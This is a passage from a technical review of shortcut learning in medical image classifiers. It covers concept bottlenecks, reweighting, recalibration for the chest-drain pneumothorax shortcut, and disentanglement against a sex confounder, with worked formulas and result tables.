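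A simple model can roughly estimate how much KnoBo still relied on the hospital. Suppose *d* is the strength of the medical evidence and *h* is the strength of the hospital shortcut. The total evidence for the right diagnosis is then *d* + *h* plus random noise when the hospital points to the right diagnosis, and *d* − *h* plus noise when it points to the wrong one. If the noise follows a standard normal distribution and the classifier is right whenever the total is positive, its accuracies in these two cases determine *d* and *h*.

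| Test | Classifier | Medical evidence, *d* | Shortcut, *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, hospital | Transformer | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| X-ray, hospital | KnoBo | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| X-ray, sex | KnoBo | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Skin, hospital | Transformer | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Skin, hospital | KnoBo | 1.0 | 0.2 |

By this estimate, KnoBo removed more than three-quarters of the hospital signal on X-rays. The remaining signal was about as strong as the medical evidence, so the two cancelled out when they disagreed, and accuracy was near 50%. The concepts were adequate for the task, because KnoBo scored 78.6% on the sex test, which uses the same two diagnoses, when the link between sex and diagnosis was reversed.

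The two hospitals in the skin test, in Barcelona and Vienna, both supplied training images, and the reversed test only changes which diagnosis comes from which hospital. So even the skin result does not come from an external test.

### Adding a path around the concepts

Yang and colleagues also tested PCBM-h, a hybrid that uses KnoBo's questions but adds a second classifier, called the residual path. The hybrid's score is *f*(*g*(*x*)) + *r*(*x*), where *f* takes only the concept scores as input and *r*, the residual path, takes the whole representation. Training fits *r* to whatever error the concepts leave, without restricting what information it uses.

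Suppose the concepts alone give the correct diagnosis a 75% probability, a loss of 0.29. In the confounded training data, the diagnosis can always be predicted from the hospital. If *r* adds 4 to the raw score of whichever diagnosis goes with the hospital, the loss drops to 0.006. In the reversed test, those 4 points go to the wrong diagnosis, and the probability of the correct one falls to 5%.

PCBM-h scored 8.2% on the reversed-hospital test for X-rays and 26.8% on the one for skin lesions. A linear classifier without concepts scored 6.8% and 27.1%, so the concept bottleneck gave almost no protection once the model could bypass it.

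The comparison with KnoBo does not isolate the effect of the residual path, because PCBM-h also scored its concepts differently, by how well the image matched the text of each question. LaBo scored concepts the same way and had no residual path, yet it reached only 14.9% and 8.6%. But LaBo chose its concepts using the confounded training data, which could also explain its low results.

### Shortcuts inside the concept scores

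KnoBo has no residual path, so any remaining hospital signal must pass through the concept scores. Suppose the hospital shifts each of the 150 scores by only 0.02, and the weights are all about 1 in size, with signs that make the shifts add up. The raw score then moves by 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20, though no single concept score looks wrong. The sign penalty makes it harder for the shifts to add up, but training can still enlarge the weights whose shifts help prediction and shrink the others.

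Some questions can lead a classifier to use spurious signals. Two medical students reviewed 300 questions sampled from KnoBo's bottleneck and from versions built with other sources. One was "Can worsening consolidation be observed?", which no single X-ray can answer. A classifier trained to answer it has to use whatever tends to accompany reports of worsening consolidation, perhaps signs that the patient is very ill. Other questions were about whether a lesion was on the extremities or on the face and scalp, and body site is one of the ten confounders.

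The captions for skin images could also introduce spurious signals. In one example, GPT-4V estimated a lesion's size from the scale in the photograph. A classifier trained on such captions could learn to treat the presence of a ruler as evidence that a lesion is large.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) explains that even accurate concept scores can carry information about the label that has nothing to do with the concept. It proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the label. One classifier predicts the label from the true values of those concepts, and another predicts it from the model's scores for them. If the second does much better, the scores contain this unrelated information.

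Correcting a model's concept scores by hand shows which part of the model is failing. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), researchers trained several bottleneck models on digits whose colour was linked to whether they were even or odd, then tested them with the link reversed. All the models failed, including the paper's own, which restricted how concepts could influence one another. When the researchers replaced that model's score for the digit with the true value, its accuracy rose to about 90%, which shows that its final step mostly worked but had been receiving bad scores.

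*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) reports that when an expert corrects a model's concepts on unfamiliar kinds of images, extra information in the concept representation can keep the model from benefiting properly. An expert at a new hospital might therefore correct every concept and still get the wrong diagnosis from the model.

### Deleting concepts and retraining

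Deleting a bad concept from a bottleneck, much as an editor flattens the asthma curve, does not always repair the model. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) gives an extreme example. A linear bottleneck had learned to recognise beds from photographs in which cats were usually present. After the researchers deleted "cat", its accuracy on beds fell to zero.

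Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, identify two reasons for such failures. The remaining concepts may partly encode the deleted one, or the model may never have learned to use the valid ones. Ordinary retraining doesn't solve this because it uses the same biased data. When Enouen and Galhotra deleted "beach" and "lake" from a model that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds, ordinary retraining made "water" one of the model's leading concepts.

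Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. It first scores every training image for those concepts. A small classifier then learns to distinguish the real pairings of scores and labels from pairings in which the labels have been shuffled. If it gives an image a probability η of coming from the shuffled set, that image gets the weight

*u* = η / (1 − η)

Suppose half of the lesions are malignant, and rulers appear beside 80% of benign lesions and 20% of malignant ones. An ideal classifier would give a weight of 0.625 to benign images with a ruler and 2.5 to malignant images with one. The two groups then have equal total weight, so the ruler no longer predicts the diagnosis. Like DISC, the method fails when the artefact separates the classes perfectly, as the confounder does in KnoBo's training sets.

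CBDebug also blends pictures of the unwanted concepts into images with low weights, as DISC does. Enouen and Galhotra tested it on ISIC trap sets that follow DISC's setup, and used GPT-3.5 to choose which concepts to delete. The table shows AUROC averaged over three training runs.

| Method | AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original bottleneck | 0.393 | 0.037 |
| Deletion only | 0.417 | 0.169 |
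| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 0.377 | 0.059 |
| Deletion and reweighting | 0.526 | 0.052 |
| Deletion and blending | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| CBDebug (reweighting and blending) | 0.580 | 0.116 |

CBDebug had the best average, but it was not far above guessing and varied widely between runs. As in KnoBo's X-ray hospital result, much of the shortcut was gone, but the model had little diagnostic skill to replace it. The concept list may be partly responsible, since only eight of its concepts were clinical, such as a blue-white veil, and the rest were generic textures such as "dotted" and "stained".

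### Guiding a network towards retinal lesions

A softer constraint lets the network use its whole representation but rewards it for representing medical concepts. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) applied this to diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, using a method called LCRReg.

They first made example images for each concept by cutting lesions, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, out of annotated photographs and pasting them onto healthy retinas. For comparison images, they pasted patches of healthy tissue instead, which helps to keep the CAVs clean in the same way as Bareeva and colleagues' pasted artefacts. One version of the method then adds this term to the loss:

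α [1 − cos(*a*, Π(*a*))]

Here *a* is the activation, and Π(*a*) is the part of it that lies along the concepts' CAVs. If the activation is (3, 4) and the only CAV is (1, 0), then Π(*a*) is (3, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the term is 0.4α. The term is zero when the activation lies entirely along the CAVs.

The researchers added artificial markers that revealed the diagnosis to the training images, then swapped the markers in the test. LCRReg helped very little when they chose settings such as α by accuracy on validation images with the same markers. Ross and colleagues had warned of this problem when choosing λ. Corbetta and colleagues therefore took their settings from an experiment with coloured shapes.

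With those settings, the benefit depended heavily on the network. When the markers accompanied every training image, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) on the reversed test rose from 43.7% to 65.7% in DenseNet121, but only from 14.6% to 16.8% in the much larger ResNet152. In InceptionV3 it rose from 18.0% to 49.1%, but fell by 13 points on images without markers. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own.

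This study also includes external tests on five collections of retinal photographs that were not used to train the classifier. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing would again score 50%.

| Method | Original collection | Average of five other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.8% | 57.2% |
| LCRReg | 94.7% | 58.3% |
| PCBM-h | 96.4% | 59.8% |
| PCBM-h with LCRReg | 95.2% | 61.2% |

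The ordinary network lost about 40 points on the other collections, and LCRReg recovered one of those points. The researchers report that the improvement is statistically significant, but it is far too small to make the classifier useful. Either shortcuts caused little of the loss, or LCRReg removed little of the network's reliance on them.

PCBM-h did better here than in the KnoBo experiments, despite its residual path. In the marker tests with validation-tuned settings, it stayed accurate until the marker accompanied every training image. KnoBo's datasets have that kind of perfect link, so they are the hardest case for a residual path. But with a pure bottleneck, which has no residual path, the retinal model did no better than guessing in the marker tests, probably because its few lesion concepts carried too little information.

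### Links drawn by a radiologist

KnoBo's expected signs come from a language model. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) instead asked a radiologist to rate the links between 11 findings and six labels as strong, weak or absent. Five of the labels are diseases or suspected diseases, and the sixth is for films with no relevant finding. Training can adjust the strength of a link but can't create one that the radiologist rated absent.

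Their model, XpertCausal, also reverses the usual direction, because diseases cause findings. The probability that finding *k* appears is

*P*(finding *k*) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) Π (1 − ηⱼₖ)

The product runs over the diseases present. ηⱼₖ is the chance that disease *j* produces the finding, and λₖ covers all other causes. For example, if pneumonia produces opacities half the time, heart failure 30% of the time and other causes 5%, the chance that a patient with both diseases has opacities is 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 67%. To diagnose a patient, the model uses Bayes' rule to weigh each combination of diseases by how common it is and how well it explains the findings, which a neural network supplies.

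On X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, XpertCausal had an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.763 for a version that could learn any link and 0.736 for a decision tree using the same concept scores. The radiologist's restrictions therefore improved accuracy even on data from the same source as the training set, unlike most of the other constraints described so far.

Without the restrictions, the model learned that a collapsed lung makes an "unremarkable" X-ray more likely, with a strength of 0.463. No radiologist would accept that link, and a reader could spot it in the model's table of links.

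Rafferty and colleagues didn't test the model on another hospital's data or on a reversed test set, so it's unknown whether the model relies less on shortcuts. As with KnoBo, a shortcut could still enter through the concept scores.

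## Chest drains and collapsed lungs: correcting the output instead of the representation

Most of the interventions so far changed a network's training, its representation or the concepts it could use. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, by Mohamed Amine Kina and Eike Petersen, instead corrects the network's output. Its test case is the chest drain, a well-studied shortcut.

### Patients who already have a diagnosis

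A lung collapses when air leaks into the space around it, a condition called pneumothorax. A chest drain lets the air out. Drains are easier to see on an X-ray than the thin edge of a collapsed lung, so a network can score well by detecting drains. A network that does this tends to miss untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect on NIH films. In the test set, 80% of the films with pneumothorax showed a drain. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without one. The researchers also clustered the pneumothorax films by latent representation, without using drain labels. Drains appeared in 17% of the films in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error cluster.

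This gap does not prove that the network used the drain, since treated collapses may also be larger or more reliably labelled. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) ran a stronger test in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, using 3,062 films from a Munich hospital. Drains appeared in 74.9% of the films with a one-sided pneumothorax and 12.7% of those without pneumothorax. An algorithm trained only on public data had an AUROC of 0.767 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.601 for those without. It could not distinguish at all between patients with undrained collapsed lungs and drained patients who had no pneumothorax. None of its training data came from Munich, so this was also an external test, and it showed that the shortcut persisted at a new hospital, as Zech and colleagues had warned it could.

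The drain can also make a model look biased by sex. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently for men and women. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) noticed that men and women also had drains at different rates. On CheXpert, the performance gap was significant with the natural mix of drains but not after they balanced the data by drain presence. They conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap, although a non-significant difference doesn't show that the gap is gone.

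### Marking the disease in the image

One early remedy was to show the network where the disease is. An ordinary label only indicates that pneumothorax is somewhere on the film. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022) compared such labels with boxes around the collapsed region and with exact outlines of it.

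They explain the idea with artificial 40 × 40 pixel images containing an 8 × 8 patch of disease and a more visible 12 × 12 spurious patch. A label for the whole image in effect marks all 1,600 pixels as diseased, including 144 from the spurious patch and only 64 from the diseased patch. An exact outline of the disease marks only those 64, so the spurious patch counts as healthy and no longer predicts the label of the pixels it covers.

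Saab and colleagues then trained networks on the SIIM-ACR collection of 12,047 chest X-rays. AUROC was 0.455 with ordinary labels, 0.720 with boxes and 0.820 with outlines on the test films that contradict the shortcut, which show either pneumothorax without a drain or a drain without pneumothorax. Over all 1,000 test films, AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.933, so most of the improvement would not have shown up in a standard test.

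Saab and colleagues estimate that outlining the pneumothorax on 10,000 positive films would add $12,200 to the cost of labelling, compared with $280 for drawing boxes. However, even 600 training films with outlines were enough for an AUROC of 0.656. Drains pose a harder problem because the tip often lies inside the collapsed region and the rest of the tube points towards it. The drain can therefore help a network find the collapsed region even when the labels are exact.

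Overlap mattered more in skin images. On Bissoto and colleagues' trap sets, AUROC rose from 0.359 with ordinary labels to 0.727 with outlines, higher than any trap-set result in the earlier sections. With boxes it was only 0.305. The boxes covered about 50% more of the image than the outlines, and so included more artefacts.

Rueckel and colleagues also tested an algorithm whose training data included an outline for every collapsed lung. On the Munich films, its AUROC was 0.892 with a drain and 0.831 without, so the gap shrank from 0.166 to 0.061. But this algorithm was also trained on films from additional hospitals, and about 3% of its training data came from Munich itself, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

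### Giving more weight to the exceptions

Other remedies keep ordinary labels but change how much each film counts. Diagnosis and drain together define four groups of patients. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied to large neural networks, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

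min over θ of max over *g* of (1 / *n*_g) Σ ℓ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, *n*_g is the number of images in group *g*, and the sum adds the loss ℓ over those images. A network that relies on the drain has a high loss on images of pneumothorax without a drain, so training has to reduce the loss on that group.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. It also fails if the network can memorise the training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group, leaving no worst group to improve. On celebrity photographs in which hair colour was linked to sex, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented memorising, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with group DRO.

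Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid labelling the training images by group. Their method, JTT, trains a first network briefly and collects the images it gets wrong, the error set *E*. It then trains a second network with the loss

λ Σ(in *E*) ℓ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ; θ) + Σ(not in *E*) ℓ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ; θ)

Suppose 750 of 1,000 patients with pneumothorax have a drain, as do 250 of 1,000 patients without pneumothorax. A first network that relies only on the drain misclassifies 500 patients, 250 in each class. With λ = 3, each of the four groups has a total weight of 750, and the drain no longer predicts the diagnosis. With λ = 10, the misclassified patients would outweigh the rest, and the absence of a drain would become a sign of pneumothorax. Liu and colleagues therefore need some validation images with group labels to choose λ. Images with incorrect diagnosis labels are also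 likely to end up in the error set, which could be a problem when software extracts the labels from radiology reports.

In Saab and colleagues' experiment, JTT raised the AUROC on films that contradict the shortcut from 0.455 to 0.559. GEORGE, which infers the groups by clustering representations and then applies group DRO, reached 0.634. Both methods did worse than training with bounding boxes.

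A third approach assumes that the network has already learned the real signs of disease. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. When the backgrounds no longer matched the birds, its accuracy in the worst group was 38.4%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it reached 94%. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), freezes the rest of the network and refits the last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group.

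In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on the skin images, some of which contain coloured stickers. Accuracy on cancers without a sticker rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without one fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some neurons responded to the lesion in images without a sticker and to the sticker in images with one. Retraining the last layer can change how much weight such a neuron gets, but it cannot separate the two responses.

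The test was flawed because none of the cancer images in the collection has a sticker, so Le and colleagues pasted stickers onto some of them. After retraining, accuracy on these images was 98.6%, far higher than on cancer images without a sticker. The new layer may have learned to tell pasted stickers from real ones.

### Moving a score from one prevalence to another

Kina and Petersen treat the drain shortcut as a problem of calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the patients it scores at 0.6 have the disease. Ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated within each group the network can recognise, so the scores reflect how common the disease is in each group. If 75% of patients with a drain have pneumothorax and 25% of the others do, a film with no other useful information gets a score of about 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without.

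A standard formula moves a score *r* from the prevalence π_g in the patient's group to a common prevalence π*:

*f*(*r*) = (π*/π_g) *r* / [(π*/π_g) *r* + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)) (1 − *r*)]

Suppose π* is 0.5. For a patient with a drain and a score of 0.6, the first term is (0.5/0.75) × 0.6 = 0.4, the second is (0.5/0.25) × 0.4 = 0.8, and the new score is 0.4/1.2 = 0.33. For a patient without a drain and a score of 0.4, the first term is 0.8, the second is 0.4, and the new score is 0.8/1.2 = 0.67.

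The calculation is simpler in odds. The formula divides the odds by 3 for patients with a drain and multiplies them by 3 for the others.

| Patient | Original score | Original odds | New odds | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 0.90 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 0.40 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

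Before the correction, the untreated patient with pneumothorax ranks below the patient with a drain but no pneumothorax. Afterwards, both patients with pneumothorax rank above both patients without it. In log-odds, the correction subtracts 1.1 from the score of every patient with a drain and adds 1.1 to the score of every patient without one. This resembles flattening the asthma term in the pneumonia model, except that the network has no visible drain term and the size of the correction comes from the prevalences.

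The formula is monotone within each group, meaning that a higher original score always gives a higher new score. So it can't change the ranking among patients with drains or among patients without them. It changes only how patients from one group rank against patients from the other.

Real networks are not perfectly calibrated, so Kina and Petersen use validation films to fit a separate correction curve for each group instead of applying the formula directly. They weight the films so that diseased and healthy ones count equally.

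### Results on CheXpert

Kina and Petersen built training sets in which 75% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the others did not. They tested each model on X-rays that follow the shortcut (pneumothorax with a drain, or neither) and X-rays that contradict it (one without the other). The combined score is the harmonic mean of the AUROCs on these two groups, which is low if either AUROC is low. They trained all of DenseNet, a standard image network. For MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, which are large pretrained medical models, they trained only a small classifier on top and left the rest frozen.

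| Model and method | Films that follow the shortcut | Films that contradict it | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet, DFR | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, ordinary training | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| MedSigLIP, recalibrated | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| MedImageInsight, ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
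| MedImageInsight, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

For DenseNet, recalibration raised the AUROC on films that contradict the shortcut from 0.23 to 0.73. It lowered the AUROC on films that agree with the shortcut from 0.995 to 0.73, although Kina and Petersen write that it raised both. The second AUROC fell because the corrected output no longer benefits from the shortcut, as at hospital A in the worked example. In the table of four patients, the correction likewise brings the first and last patients closer together, from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.75 and 0.25.

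Kina and Petersen conclude that the network's representation still contained the diagnostic information and that the final classifier was the main bottleneck. Their result supports the stronger claim that the network's final score also contained useful information about the disease, because recalibration uses nothing else from the network.

The frozen models did better overall, but after recalibration their AUROC was higher on films that contradict the shortcut than on films that follow it. If the drain had no influence left, and collapsed lungs were equally easy to see with and without one, the two AUROCs should be about equal. The correction may have gone too far and made a drain count as evidence against pneumothorax. Or treated collapses may be harder to see because the drain has already removed much of the air.

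The comparison with DFR is not quite fair either, because the recalibrated model receives the drain status of every new patient and DFR does not. Kina and Petersen also tested a training penalty that needs no drain status at use. It is zero when the average score is the same with and without a drain, both among patients with pneumothorax and among those without:

½ σ(average scores with pneumothorax) + ½ σ(average scores without pneumothorax)

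Each σ is the standard deviation between the two drain groups. For the four patients in the earlier table, the penalty is 0.25 with the original scores and 0.04 with the new ones. On MedImageInsight, a version of this penalty gave the best combined score in the study, 0.83. On DenseNet, it scored higher than an older penalty (0.68) that makes the drain harder to detect in the representation.

### What the hospital would need to know

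The CheXpert test set has only 100 films, 25 for each combination of drain and diagnosis, so each AUROC compares 25 films with 25 others. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.73 runs from about 0.59 to 0.87. The rise from 0.23 is far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the better methods is uncertain.

Many of the drain labels came from another network, which had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test films. To limit errors, Kina and Petersen kept only the films whose scores from that network were in the highest or lowest tenth, so the experiment leaves out the films on which a drain is hard to see.

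A hospital could not leave those films out, and recalibration depends on knowing whether each patient has a drain. Suppose a patient without pneumothorax has a drain and a score of 0.6. Recalibrating with the correct drain status lowers the score to 0.33, but if the system misses the drain, the score rises to 0.82. Automatic detection might be accurate enough. *Review of Artificial Intelligence for Automated Assessment of Lines, Drains, and Airways* (2026) cites models that detected chest drains with an AUROC of 0.99. The hospital's records might also show who has a drain.

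In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, recalibration would raise every patient's score without improving the ranking. An alarm threshold of 0.5 on the new scores would correspond to 0.25 on the old ones, so the model would catch more untreated patients and raise more false alarms. A hospital could get the same effect by lowering the threshold on the old scores.

The new scores are not risks either. If 2% of the department's patients have pneumothorax, the same formula turns a score of 0.67 into a risk of about 4%. Kina and Petersen did not test their models at another hospital, where both prevalences would probably differ from those in the training data.

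### SpurCon

In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) also keep a pretrained network frozen, but use information about devices only in training. They label 10 films by hand for each combination of diagnosis and device, 40 in all, and average the representations separately for films with and without a device. Every other training film gets the device label of the average it is closer to. On CheXpert, these predicted labels had an AUROC of 0.973.

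A small added network then learns a new representation *z*. For each film *i*, it minimises

−Σₖ αₖ · mean over *p* in set *k* of ln [*e*^(cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*ₚ)/τ) / Σₐ *e*^(cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*ₐ)/τ)]

Here *p* is a film with the same diagnosis as film *i*, *a* runs over all other films in the batch, and τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss falls when films with the same diagnosis have similar representations. Pairs from the same patient that differ only in the device get the highest weight, α = 4. Pairs from the same patient with the same device status get 2, and all other pairs with the same diagnosis get 1. X-rays of one patient before and after a procedure are useful because much else in the image stays the same.

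In the training data, about 98% of the films with pneumothorax showed a device and 98% of the normal films did not. The table gives accuracy in the lowest-scoring of the four groups on 2,479 test films.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen network, simple classifier | 35.6% |
| Same, with rare groups weighted more | 71.0% |
| JTT | 57.3% |
| DFR | 58.6% |
| SpurCon | 73.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from weighting the training films. The training data had 13,733 normal films without a device and 277 with one, so each normal film with a device counted about 50 times as much as one without. SpurCon added only two points. JTT and DFR scored lower, but they used a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, while SpurCon used one pretrained on medical images, so the scores don't show that JTT and DFR are worse methods.

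The task was also easier than a radiologist's. Nadir and colleagues compared pneumothorax films only with those labelled "No Finding", which left out patients with other lung diseases. Their device label covered any medical device, so the result is not specific to drains.

### Surgical tools and lighting

Some shortcuts do not divide patients into groups. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that guides surgeons during keyhole removal of the gallbladder by colouring the parts of the camera image where cutting is safe or dangerous. Experienced surgeons keep their instruments in the safe zone, so the model can learn that tissue near an instrument is safe. If a less experienced surgeon then moves a tool into a dangerous area, the model might mark that area as safe.

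To test for this, Protserov and colleagues found pairs of video frames in which the tools had moved but the background had hardly changed. They compared the model's two predictions using the Dice score, which is 1 when the coloured zones match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. The average over 23 clips was 0.873, and the worst clip scored 0.668.

To fix this, they pasted pictures of tools at random positions in the training images. With two tools per image, the average rose to 0.908 and the worst clip to 0.765. Black shapes with the outline of a tool raised the average only to 0.879, so the gain did not come only from covering part of the image. DFR left the average unchanged at 0.872. Recalibration by group would be hard to apply here because a tool can be anywhere in the image and the model classifies every pixel.

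Lighting had a similar effect, because surgeons point the light at the area they are working on. When the researchers simulated extra light inside the predicted safe zone, 5% of the pixels that the model had classified as dangerous switched to safe. Training with random changes in lighting cut this to 1.5%.

Accuracy on the ordinary test images hardly changed, as Protserov and colleagues had expected. The data came from 136 institutions in 37 countries, but surgeons everywhere operate in ways that link tools with safe zones. The researchers point out that the shortcut would raise the model's score at another hospital too, so testing there would not expose it. Comparing the model's output across the frame pairs does expose it, but this measures only whether the predictions stay the same, not whether they are right. The researchers have not yet tested the model on operations by less experienced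 surgeons, whom they expect the shortcut to harm most.

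## Patient sex and fluid around the lungs: a controlled comparison of training methods

Most of SpurCon's improvement came from giving more weight to rare groups of training images. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) test how much this reweighting helps on its own, and whether also keeping the confounder out of the latent representation helps further. They compare ten ways of training a network on the same chest X-rays to diagnose pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with the patient's sex as the confounder.

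### Making sex predict the diagnosis

Müller and Berens took X-rays from CheXpert and discarded training images until 95% of those left showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the benchmark, lists 10,400 X-rays of men with an effusion, 10,400 of women without one, 546 of men without one and 546 of women with one. Learning that a patient is male therefore multiplies the odds of an effusion by about 19, as the marker did at hospital A in the worked example.

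The main tests use two sets of films. In CheXpert's original test set, sex and effusion are only weakly linked. In the reversed test set, 95% of the films show the combinations of sex and effusion that were rare in training. A model that ranked patients by sex alone would have an AUROC of about 0.95 on films like the training data and 0.05 on the reversed set.

### Rebalancing and adversarial training

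Rebalancing draws the rare films repeatedly until all four combinations of sex and diagnosis are equally common. With the counts above, each rare film appears about 19 times as often as an ordinary one. Sex then no longer predicts the diagnosis, but rebalancing adds no new patients, and the network could memorise the rare films.

Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to read the patient's sex from the latent representation. The encoder, the part of the network that computes the representation, has to help the effusion classifier and hinder the sex classifier. It minimises

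*L*(effusion) − λ *L*(sex)

where each *L* is a cross-entropy loss. The sex classifier meanwhile minimises *L*(sex).

A gradient reversal layer lets one training procedure do both, as in Bissoto and colleagues' work on artefacts in skin images. If raising one number in the representation would make sex easier to predict, the reversed gradient adjusts the encoder to lower it.

### Splitting the representation

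The remaining methods give the confounder a place of its own. The encoder turns each X-ray into just four numbers. The first two, *z*₁, go to the effusion classifier, and the other two, *z*₂, go to the sex classifier. Training minimises

½ *L*(effusion from *z*₁) + ½ *L*(sex from *z*₂) + λ *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

*D* measures how strongly *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on each other. Because *z*₂ has to encode sex, making *z*₁ independent of *z*₂ should remove sex from *z*₁. The weight λ trades accuracy against independence. Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary training in this comparison, and nothing keeps sex out of *z*₁. If λ is very large, the network can minimize the penalty by making *z*₁ the same for every patient, which also removes the information needed for the diagnosis.

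Müller and Berens tried three versions of *D*. Distance correlation compares pairs of patients. For each pair *i* and *j* in a batch, it takes the distance between their *z*₁ values and the distance between their *z*₂ values, then centres both tables of distances so that every row and column averages zero. With *A* and *B* as the centred tables,

*D* = √[ Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *A*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *B*ᵢⱼ²) ]

The result is high if patients who are far apart in *z*₁ also tend to be far apart in *z*₂. With unlimited data, it is zero only when the two parts are independent.

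Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reveals about the other. A method called MINE estimates it with another small network, *T*, which learns to give high scores to real pairs (*z*₁ and *z*₂ from the same X-ray) and low scores to shuffled pairs (from different X-rays):

*D* = max over *T* of { mean of *T* on real pairs − ln(mean of *e*ᵀ on shuffled pairs) }

If the parts are independent, real and shuffled pairs have the same distribution, so the best achievable value is zero. The method is slow because *T* needs several updates for each encoder update.

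The third measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a similarity function *k* that is largest for identical points and falls towards zero as they move apart:

*D* = mean *k*(*z*₁, *z*₁′) + mean *k*(*z*₂, *z*₂′) − 2 × mean *k*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

The averages run over pairs of images, and the prime marks a second image. This formula tests whether *z*₁ and *z*₂ have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. If *z*₂ were an exact copy of *z*₁, the two would be as dependent as possible, yet the penalty would be at or slightly below zero.

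### Results on chest X-rays

The table gives averages over five training runs. The leakage column shows how often a simple classifier could tell a patient's sex from the part of the representation used to predict effusion. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training method | AUROC, original test | AUROC, reversed test | Leakage of sex | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
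| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% | 23 |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 5 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 60% | 1 |

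Rebalancing alone raised the AUROC on the reversed test from 0.46 to 0.84. The best methods reached 0.85, but the standard deviation between runs was three to five points, too large to distinguish them from rebalancing. Rebalancing was also one of the fastest methods.

The AUROC on the original test also rose, from 0.79 to 0.88. That gain mostly makes up for performance lost because of how the researchers had selected the training films. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) trained a network in the ordinary way on CheXpert's natural mix of patients, and it detected effusion with an AUROC of 0.87. This comparison is rough because the networks and test films differ.

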